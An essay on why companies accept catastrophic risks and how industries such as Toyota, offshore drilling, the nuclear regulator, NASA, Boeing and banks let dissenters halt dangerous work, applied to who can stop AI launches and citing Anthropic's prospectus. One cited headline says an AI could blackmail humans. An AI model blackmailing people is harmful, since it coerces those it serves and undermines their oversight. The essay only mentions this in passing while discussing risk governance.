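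Suppose a firm worth 1,000 can release a product that gains it 300 with probability 95% and causes harm of 10,000 with probability 5%.

| Who | If it goes well (95%) | If it goes badly (5%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owners | +300 | −1,000 | +235 |
| Victims the firm can't compensate | 0 | −9,000 | −450 |
| Society as a whole | +300 | −10,000 | −215 |

The owners should release the product despite knowing that it has a 5% chance of destroying their firm. They would still release it if a tester convinced them that the chance was 15%, because releasing it is worthwhile for them up to a limit of 300/1,300, or about 23%. For society the limit is 300/10,300, or about 3%. These figures leave out any benefit to customers, which would raise society's limit somewhat.

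Pat Akey and Ian Appel found evidence of the effect in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Afterward the subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, mostly because they invested less in pollution control. This was a modest increase in routine pollution, and none of the parent companies was risking its survival.

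### Firms with nothing left to lose

The incentive is stronger in a firm close to failure. A firm with assets of 100 and debts of 120 would leave its owners nothing if it closed today. It might instead make a bet with a 20% chance of gaining 100 and an 80% chance of losing 60. The bet loses 28 on average, but if it succeeds the firm has 200, repays its debts and leaves 80 for the owners. The bet is therefore worth 16 to them. The lenders would recover 100 if the firm closed, but can expect only 56 if it makes the bet. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The owners of a firm with the same debts and assets of 300 would refuse the bet, because they would bear the whole average loss of 28.

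Many American savings and loan associations were in this position in the early 1980s, after rising interest rates cut the value of their old mortgages. The government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money, and some insolvent associations invested it in speculative property. The crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion. George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in *Looting* (1993) that some of the owners were paying themselves as much as they could before the collapse, with no hope that the investments would succeed.

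Companies in trouble don't always take bigger risks, though. In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016), Erik Gilje found that American oil and gas producers moved toward safer drilling projects as they approached financial distress. Lenders often restrict what a struggling borrower may do, and managers want to keep their jobs. The future victims of an AI accident have no loan contract with the company, so they can't restrict it in that way.

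### Managers who expect to beat the odds

In both examples the owners know the odds and accept them, but real managers often think about risk differently. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (James March and Zur Shapira, 1987) brought together interviews and surveys of executives, most of whom said they would not take a risk that could jeopardize their firm's survival, as the objection predicts.

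But the executives sharply distinguished taking risks from gambling. In their view, a good manager uses skill and information to improve the odds that a gambler has to accept. When researchers gave them a problem with fixed odds, executives tended to look for ways to change the odds before deciding. They paid more attention to how bad an outcome could be than to its probability, and tended to ignore very unlikely outcomes, however serious.

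A manager like this can sincerely refuse to risk the company's survival and still end up risking it. If a tester reports a 10% chance of disaster, the manager may take that as the risk before a capable team has worked to reduce it. Sometimes this is correct, because safeguards can lower the risk. Promotion probably makes overconfidence worse, since the people who reach the top are mostly those whose earlier risks turned out well, whether through skill or luck.

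### The banks before 2008

Several large companies destroyed themselves in 2008. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers held about $30 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' money, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of those assets could wipe out the shareholders. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008. Its competitor Bear Stearns had collapsed that March and been sold in a rescue deal.

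Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives received about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman from cash bonuses and share sales. This fits risk shifting, because executives who have already banked that much can afford to lose what they still have invested in the bank.

Bank chief executives' losses in the 2008 financial crisis suggest that they did not knowingly accept risks that could destroy their banks, since they would presumably have sold their shares earlier if they had known what was coming. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz examined nearly 100 banks and found that chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis and had lost about $30 million each on average. Banks did no better when their chief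 executives had more of their wealth tied to that of shareholders. James Cayne of Bear Stearns sold shares for $61 million that had once been worth about $1 billion.

For *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong traced the personal home purchases of 400 managers who worked with packaged mortgages, and compared them with those of lawyers and of analysts who covered other industries. The mortgage managers did not sell before prices fell, and some groups of them bought more property during the boom, so most of them seem to have believed in what they were selling.

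Some people did see the danger. Richard Bowen, a manager who checked the quality of mortgages at Citigroup, found in 2006 that about 60% of the loans the bank was buying from other lenders in one line of business did not meet its standards. He warned his superiors repeatedly, and in November 2007 he emailed Robert Rubin, a senior figure on the board. At Lehman, two senior executives opposed adding more risky property investments. Top managers heard their objections but thought they were buying while timid competitors held back. Anton Valukas, the court's examiner in the Lehman bankruptcy, found that the bank had raised its overall risk limit in steps from $2.3 billion to $4 billion and had left some of its riskiest holdings out of its stress tests.

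Angelo Mozilo, who ran the large mortgage lender Countrywide, comes closest to having knowingly accepted such a risk. In 2006 he wrote to colleagues that he had never seen a more toxic product than one of the company's own loans. Countrywide kept lending, but Mozilo reduced his own exposure by selling about $140 million of its shares between November 2006 and October 2007. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of misleading investors, and he settled for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

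At other banks, belief in the danger led to caution. Goldman Sachs began cutting its exposure to mortgages in December 2006 after a run of losses. The banks' behavior mostly supports a weaker form of the objection. Executives who expected a disaster usually tried to reduce their own exposure or their bank's, and most of those who stayed exposed didn't expect one. But an executive who expects an AI system to threaten everyone can't escape the danger by selling shares.

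### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to consider a risk to everyone, including themselves. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller told a small group in Berkeley that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If this released enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, still took the idea seriously enough to visit his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation in Michigan.

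Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared two quantities:

- the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce each second at a given temperature
- the energy that the hot gas would lose each second as radiation

The fire can sustain itself only if it produces more energy than it loses. The three physicists deliberately assumed that the nuclei would react very readily, and still found that the losses were larger at every temperature. The losses came closest to the energy produced at a temperature far beyond what the bombs of the day could create in a large volume of air, and even there they were about 1.6 times as large. The physicists concluded that the fire could not reasonably be expected to spread, but they recommended further work because the argument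 was complicated and had little experimental support.

A famous story about the risk comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The story is unreliable. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and Bethe insisted in 1976 that nobody had ever calculated such a probability. The surviving report supports him, because it gives a ratio of two energies rather than a probability. Converting one to the other would require estimating the chance that the physics was wrong. Compton's own condition in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), was stricter than the one in the story. He wrote that the bomb must never be made without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite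 the air or the sea.

A three-in-a-million risk is also more serious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss was about 7,000 lives, even without counting later generations. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that a risk calculation can also be mistaken. If there was one chance in a thousand that the physicists had made a serious error, and the risk in that case was 1%, the possible error alone would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times the original figure.

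Los Alamos did make such an error with a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. It reacted strongly, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected. Fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

The Manhattan Project scientists behaved better than the pessimistic view of organizations would predict. They investigated whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, a danger that could have ended their project, and there is little sign that they went ahead believing the risk was substantial. On the evening before the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether it would happen. Still, a handful of people settled the question in secret, without consulting the world's other 2.3 billion people.

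### Why someone would risk their own life

Limited liability protects a shareholder's house and savings, but it doesn't explain why people would knowingly help create a risk to their own lives. They may think the risk is small, hope to gain something enormous, or believe that a rival would create the same risk without them.

A risk can look small when the people taking it assess it in pieces. If a company makes 20 major releases and the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 10%, the chance for each release is about 0.5%. An executive willing to accept up to a 5% chance of catastrophe per release would approve all 20, and nobody would have to approve the total risk of 10%.

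People can accept a risk they fully understand when the benefits are large. Carlsmith remarked that people often risk death for power or discovery. Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, used to demonstrate how close a plutonium core was to a chain reaction by using a screwdriver to keep two metal half-shells from closing around it. The same core had already killed a colleague, and Fermi had reportedly told Slotin that he would be dead within a year. In May 1946 the screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. More recently, about 1% of people attempting Everest for the first time have died there, and many people still pay to climb it.

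Climbers mostly risk their own lives. An executive who accepts a 1% chance of human extinction takes about the same personal risk as a first-time Everest climber, but also imposes an expected loss of about 80 million lives on everyone else. This is again risk shifting, but it doesn't depend on limited liability, because even an executive who gives full weight to their own death is counting only one of eight billion deaths.

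The hoped-for gains from AI are also unusually personal. Dario Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI might double the human lifespan. An executive with 40 years left to live might think that safe AI would add another 40. If they cared only about their own expected years of life, and had to choose between releasing the AI now and never having it, they would release it at any risk of death below 50%.

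The hope of enormous benefits is a reason to build AI eventually, but a poor reason to skip a few months of testing. Suppose two more years of safety work would cut the risk of a fatal AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%. A healthy 50-year-old has roughly a 1% chance of dying in those two years, so even a completely selfish executive of that age should wait.

The remaining explanation is pressure from rivals. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup until 2007, told a government inquiry that no single bank had the credibility to stop making risky loans to private equity firms while the others continued. This argument has been part of OpenAI's thinking from the start. In May 2015, months before they founded the company, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

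Whether the argument works depends on how a release affects the rival. Suppose an executive thinks her own system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the rival's has a 20% chance.

| What happens | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| She holds back and the rival releases | 20% |
| She releases and the rival then holds back | 10% |
| Both release | 28% |

If the rival is certain to release when she holds back, releasing makes her safer only if it has at least a 44% chance of making the rival hold back. If her release makes the rival hurry, she is less safe. The rival may also be making the same calculation about its own system, in which case both companies release, each believing that its own system is safer.

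### What AI executives say about the danger

Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 interview, Amodei described the risk more broadly, as anything going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. Musk has usually put the chance of annihilation at 10% to 20%.

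Even 10% is more than 30,000 times the threshold in Buck's story. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because these are guesses about all future AI, whoever builds it, while the physicists were considering a single explosion. An executive can put the overall risk at 10% and still think the next model is harmless, or that the company's work reduces that risk.

The estimates may also be insincere. Talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, and saying nothing would look careless. But Musk sounded candid at the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025. He said AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos gave much the same reason for staying.

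Staff at these companies can be just as gloomy. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that other employees think their bosses have lost touch with the danger. On that view, companies accept the risk more because their leaders think disaster is unlikely than because they are greedy.

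Amodei called that same month for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released two new versions of Claude on November 9 and set a price range for its initial public offering the next day. This doesn't contradict what Amodei wrote, because he had argued for slowing down across the industry, but it shows that a belief in catastrophic risk can have little effect on a company's plans for the month.

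### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

To sell those shares, Anthropic had to describe the dangers in a legal document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledges that people have raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors there is "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate.

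Lawyers have good reason to list every danger in such a filing, because investors can sue over one that a company knew about and left out. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's executives expect a catastrophe. But the chief executive signed the filing, which rules out the explanation that concerns about the general danger never reached the top of the company. A tester's finding about a particular model could still get lost on its way up.

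Critics complain about what the filing leaves out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. The law requires companies to disclose only risks to their investors, which covers the first row of the table of owners and victims but not the second.

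Anthropic comes close to describing the second row in its discussion of insurance. Shavell's paper considers compulsory liability insurance as a remedy for risk shifting, because insurers who must pay for harm will charge careless companies more. Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover the damage. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, but David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic of that size, the developer could pay for only a small part of the harm.

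Gambling for resurrection doesn't fit Anthropic at present. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, by thezvi's reading of the filing, and the share sale brought in tens of billions more. But it has also promised to spend about $900 billion over the next two decades, mostly on computing. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, and a full year at that rate would bring in slightly less than the payments due. If sales stopped growing, fixed payments of this size could push the company toward the position of the firm with assets of 100 and debts of 120.

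Anthropic makes the argument about rivals in its filing too, saying that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It also warns that an accident at any AI company could bring a public backlash against all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A competitor's recklessness could therefore hurt Anthropic even if it held back its own models, which gives it less reason to hold back alone and more reason to want rules for everyone.

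The company has sometimes held back anyway. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that the company limited the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability, and says this may have cost it revenue. The company's legal form also requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects, so they have some freedom to turn down money for the sake of safety.

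By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to investors, they had ordered about six times as many shares as were for sale, despite the warnings. This demand is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone, so an investor choosing between them has no financial reason to consider that possibility.

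## How other industries give dissenters the power to stop

An executive who has accepted a risk, knowingly or not, will usually go ahead unless someone else can prevent it. In several dangerous industries, ordinary staff have stop authority, the formal power to halt work or a launch, and people who want to continue can't simply override it. Elsewhere, dissenters have weaker rights, such as a hearing and a written answer.

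### The cord above the assembly line

At a Toyota plant, any assembly line worker who notices a problem can pull an overhead cord, which turns on a light and calls over a team leader. The line keeps moving at first. If the leader can deal with the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, a second pull cancels the alarm. Otherwise, that section of the line stops until they have fixed it. Once a worker has pulled the cord, the line will stop unless someone who has looked at the problem decides to keep it going.

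Steve Schifferes reported for the BBC in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan with the same kind of cord pulled it twice a week. He blamed the low number on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study of Georgetown gives a much higher figure than the BBC's, nearly a dozen pulls per worker per shift, about one of which stopped the line. The two counts probably measure different things, but by either count, pulling the cord at Toyota is routine and doesn't take courage.

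In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, and staffed it mostly with people who had worked there before. The old plant had been notorious for bad quality, and the new one soon built some of GM's best cars. Toyota gave workers a cord they could pull to stop the assembly line, but it also brought new training, new managers and a promise to avoid layoffs, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement. The promise may have made workers more willing to pull the cord.

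### Stopping work on an oil rig

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, US regulators issued a rule in 2013 that lets everyone on an offshore oil or gas facility, including contractors, stop a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work can resume only when the facility's designated holder of "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is gone and records the decision in writing. The employer may not punish the person who stopped the work.

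There seems to be no public count of how often workers use this power. The title of a 2018 study by David Weber and colleagues, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done," comes from one worker's remark.

Before the accident on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig's owner, Transocean, told its workers to stop unsafe operations. In a survey weeks earlier, about half of the workers interviewed said they could report a risky situation without reprisal, according to the *New York Times*. But fear may not have been the main problem. On April 20, the crew got an alarming result from a pressure test of the well, convinced themselves it had a harmless explanation and carried on. The blowout killed 11 people. The authority to stop work doesn't help if the people who have it believe they are safe. A rule about imminent danger is also easier to apply to a gas leak than to a suspicion about what an AI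 system might do next month.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects nuclear plants, so its staff mostly disagree about documents. If a document needs an employee's signature, the employee can refuse to sign, and their reasons go into the file with a manager's reply. Any employee can also challenge an established agency position by filing a differing professional opinion. A small panel of people who did not work on the matter then reviews it, and the dissenter can nominate candidates for one of the seats. The head of the office reads the panel's report and issues a written decision. A dissenter who loses can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior staff official, and can ask the agency to publish the case.

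In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one of these opinions. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its license allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it was safe. The panel disagreed with him in 2014, and he lost his appeal that September. The plant ran throughout. Peck may have been wrong, and he did get independent reviewers, a reasoned answer and a public record. But he could not make anyone turn off a reactor while reviewers considered his argument.

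Judging by the case numbers, staff file only a handful of these opinions a year. Managers may settle most disputes earlier, or employees may not think filing is worth the trouble. In 2016 seven of the agency's engineers petitioned their employer as private citizens, using a procedure meant for the public, over an electrical fault that could affect nearly every US plant. An internal study two years later found that some employees who had used the dissent procedures believed their careers had suffered.

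### NASA's second chain of command

After the Columbia accident, investigators told NASA to give control of the shuttle's technical requirements, and all waivers of them, to engineers with no responsibility for schedule or cost. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA first proposed a system of personal "warrants" for engineers, modeled on the Navy's submarine safety program. NASA later moved to a simpler arrangement for all its projects, in which each project has engineers and safety staff who are funded and managed separately from it.

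These people hold what NASA calls technical authority, which the agency's head, the Administrator, delegates to them through their own chain of managers. A project needs their approval to depart from one of their requirements. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, an older guide, the project manager must either accept their direction on such requirements or ask for a review higher up.

Anyone at NASA, however junior, can also file a formal dissent against a decision. NASA (2020) sets out the procedure in its governance handbook:

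1. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go through the formal process.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the result can appeal one level at a time, up to the Administrator.
5. Any manager who rejects the dissent has to explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.

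The joint statement of facts is a good way to keep caveats from vanishing between reports, because the dissenter helps write what the next manager reads. But the handbook rules out "vague or unyielding opposition", which would exclude a tester who could say only that a model felt slightly off. A dissent also doesn't automatically stop work. Under NASA's project rules, people should settle the dispute before acting if possible, but the project manager can "proceed at risk" in the meantime after telling the next level up.

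NASA doesn't appear to publish how many dissents it receives. Its training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, claim numerous examples of dissents leading to improvements but give no total. In 2018 NASA reviewed whether the arrangement still met the Columbia investigators' intent. The decision memo, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), kept the independent funding and ordered managers to explain to the workforce how to raise a dissent, which suggests that not everyone knew.

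The best-known test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both formally voted "no-go" because insulating foam might still break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He said publicly that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later by leaving less time for the remaining flights. Scolese and O'Connor did not fight the decision, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could have sheltered in the space station. The shuttle returned safely. Unlike the managers before the Challenger launch, Griffin knew exactly who objected and why, but their objections could not stop him from launching.

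In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the space station in Starliner, a Boeing capsule that had lost five thrusters on the way there. While engineers argued, reporters asked about formal dissents. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), officials replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from. The safety chief said he was "hyper-focused" on combating organizational silence, even if that slowed things down. On August 24 NASA's leaders decided unanimously to bring the capsule back empty.

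Officials denied at the time that the meetings had been heated. Investigators later interviewed 66 people and heard about yelling and optimistic presentations that felt like lobbying. They also heard that some people believed NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that one person compared opposing the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA admitted in February 2026 that wanting two companies to fly astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

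The formal procedure had not made it easy for people to disagree. NASA still made the cautious choice, and it helped that the astronauts could go home in another company's capsule. Starliner landed safely without a crew, but one of its thrusters failed during the return. If that thruster's only backup had also failed, a crew on board would have died. Before the flight, NASA had accepted the risk of thruster trouble without resolving its cause, and the dissent procedure did not prevent that. That same month, NASA reported that its outside safety panel had named technical authority as one of the connected causes of the agency's biggest challenges.

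### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's employees approve much of the work. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, were supposed to act for the FAA when they certified a design, but Boeing paid them and its managers supervised them. Under an earlier system, such engineers dealt directly with the FAA.

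They certified much of the 737 MAX, an old design with new, larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down if the plane climbed too steeply. Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations and gained more power over the plane during development, while relying on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two planes, which crashed, killing 346 people.

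The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its final report on the 737 MAX in September 2020. It describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Certification guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 another representative asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS. It could, but Boeing didn't change the design.

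Boeing had surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered all their work, not just the MAX, and it doesn't show that pressure silenced the four who knew about the simulator test. They may have thought that somebody else had told the FAA, or that the problem was solved.

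The people above them were not independent enough either. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, including a dispute over whether debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

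Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed the head of the program in June 2018 to say that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that Boeing should pause production. In a later meeting, he said the military would stop for such concerns. By his account, the program's head replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Nobody has shown that problems in the factory caused the 737 MAX crashes. But Pierson had to ask permission to stop production and didn't get it, whereas even a new hire at Toyota could stop the line by pulling a cord.

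In January 2020, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that delegating aircraft certification to manufacturers was basically sound. Congress kept the system but gave the FAA a say in which employees do the work and made it illegal to interfere with them. In 2024, another expert panel found that Boeing had made these employees more independent. Managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and whom to furlough first.

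### What gives a dissent force

| Arrangement | Who can trigger it | Does work stop in the meantime? | Who can end or override it | How often people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's cord | Any line worker | Yes, unless someone solves the problem quickly | A team leader who has looked | At least 2,000 times a week at one plant |
| Offshore stop-work authority | Anyone on the facility | Yes, at once | The person with ultimate work authority | No public count |
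| Nuclear regulator's differing opinions | Any employee | Usually not | The head of the office, then a senior official | Apparently a handful a year |
| NASA's formal dissent | Anyone, at any rank | Not necessarily | Each higher level, up to the Administrator | No public count |

In other industries, an objection stops work automatically when the stoppage is short and inexpensive. When a stoppage could last months, the dissenter gets a hearing instead, and the plan may go ahead in the meantime. Stopping an AI launch is closer in cost to one of these long stoppages, although a release can be harder to undo than a flaw in a car door is to fix.

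Six conditions seem to decide whether a dissent has any effect:

- The dissenter can see the evidence. The FAA's engineers couldn't object to a simulator result they had never heard of.
- The dissenter's manager, pay and budget are outside the project. Boeing's representatives had legal authority from the FAA but depended on Boeing for their raises.
- The dissenter can stop the work. Peck could only ask the agency to do it.
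- Whoever rejects the objection has to answer it in writing. Griffin's reasons were open to criticism because he gave them.
- Nobody can punish the dissenter. Otherwise people leave the cord alone, as at Ford.
- The work waits while the dispute is unresolved. If it goes ahead, the answer may come too late to matter.

These conditions depend on each other. Without access to the test results, a safety officer with the power to stop a launch will rarely know when to use that power. Even with full access, an officer who has no protection may prefer not to look. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can appoint an official critic who gives the appearance of scrutiny but changes nothing. They cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the role as an exercise. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to record safety objections, answer them in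 writing and send them up a reporting chain separate from the managers trying to release the system.

The listed conditions come from a few famous cases, so they are closer to hypotheses than tested rules. NASA had most of them in place on paper in 2024.

### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer better data, because many of them faced the same crisis at the same time. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies for *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They read company filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if:

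- its chief risk officer was a senior executive, and one of the five best paid
- the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's
- the board's risk committee met often and included an outside director with banking experience

They measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average return on a bank's shares during its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

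Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive lost less of their market value in the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by following the same banks over time, but a bank that replaces a reckless chief executive may change its risk office and its lending at the same time. The index measures rank and pay, not whether a risk officer ever blocked a deal, which nobody outside the banks could see. Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to AI companies, because a bank can judge a loan's risk from decades of defaults, while an AI safety officer has much less evidence to use.

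The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these losses, it began the submarine program that NASA first tried to copy, and it has lost one submarine since, the *Scorpion* in 1968. Kroll and colleagues point out that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to get it back into service sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, and submarines improved in other ways too, but few safety programs have gone half a century without a loss.

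### False stops and empty signatures

Every power to stop will sometimes stop the wrong thing. Suppose 200 employees can each halt a launch on their own, and each has a 1% chance of doing so by mistake. The chance of at least one false stop is

$$1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Toyota can tolerate false stops because they are usually over quickly. If false stops delayed every AI model by a month, managers would soon take away the power to call them.

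A stop is worth its cost $c$ when $pL>c$, where $p$ is the chance that the danger is real and $L$ is the loss the stop would prevent. If a disaster would cost $9 billion and a one-day pause costs $5 million, the pause is worthwhile if $p$ is above about 0.06%. A month's delay that costs $300 million is worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 3.3%. A company could therefore let many people pause a launch for a day on little evidence, and require better evidence to extend it.

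Dissent can also drag on without stopping any work. Hyde and colleagues call this "churn" when it happens because an unhappy engineer never files a formal dissent, or holds up decisions by threatening to file one. They say churn most often arises when people keep arguing about a risk after the program has accepted it. A formal process with an end helps managers as well as dissenters, because it lets managers close an argument.

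A required sign-off can become a formality. In a 2009 trial at eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once teams paused to go through a safety checklist together. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, nearly all reported almost perfect compliance, but David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that the death rate had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been chance. One likely reason is that some teams ticked the boxes without discussing the items. An AI company that requires a safety officer's signature before each release could likewise see little benefit if the officer never refuses to sign.

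A strong safety office can even make other people less careful. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the riskier new derivatives. They argue that trading managers policed themselves less once risk was somebody else's job, and that the new officers wanted to maximize returns. Their finding is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, since having a risk officer is different from having a powerful one. At NASA, project managers remain ultimately responsible for safety even after a technical authority has reviewed their work, so they can't use the reviewer's approval as an excuse.

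## Who can stop a launch at an AI company

No frontier AI company appears to let an ordinary employee halt a launch as a Toyota worker can halt the production line. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies and finds that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Someone still has to decide that those conditions have been met and make the people who want to launch accept the decision.

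### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards for a new model and makes a recommendation. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he names then decides, and can accept whatever risk remains. The company's leaders appoint the group's members.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so no test score can halt a launch by itself.

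The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has more formal power. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if it was within the company's own risk thresholds. The Foundation can also appoint and dismiss the company's directors.

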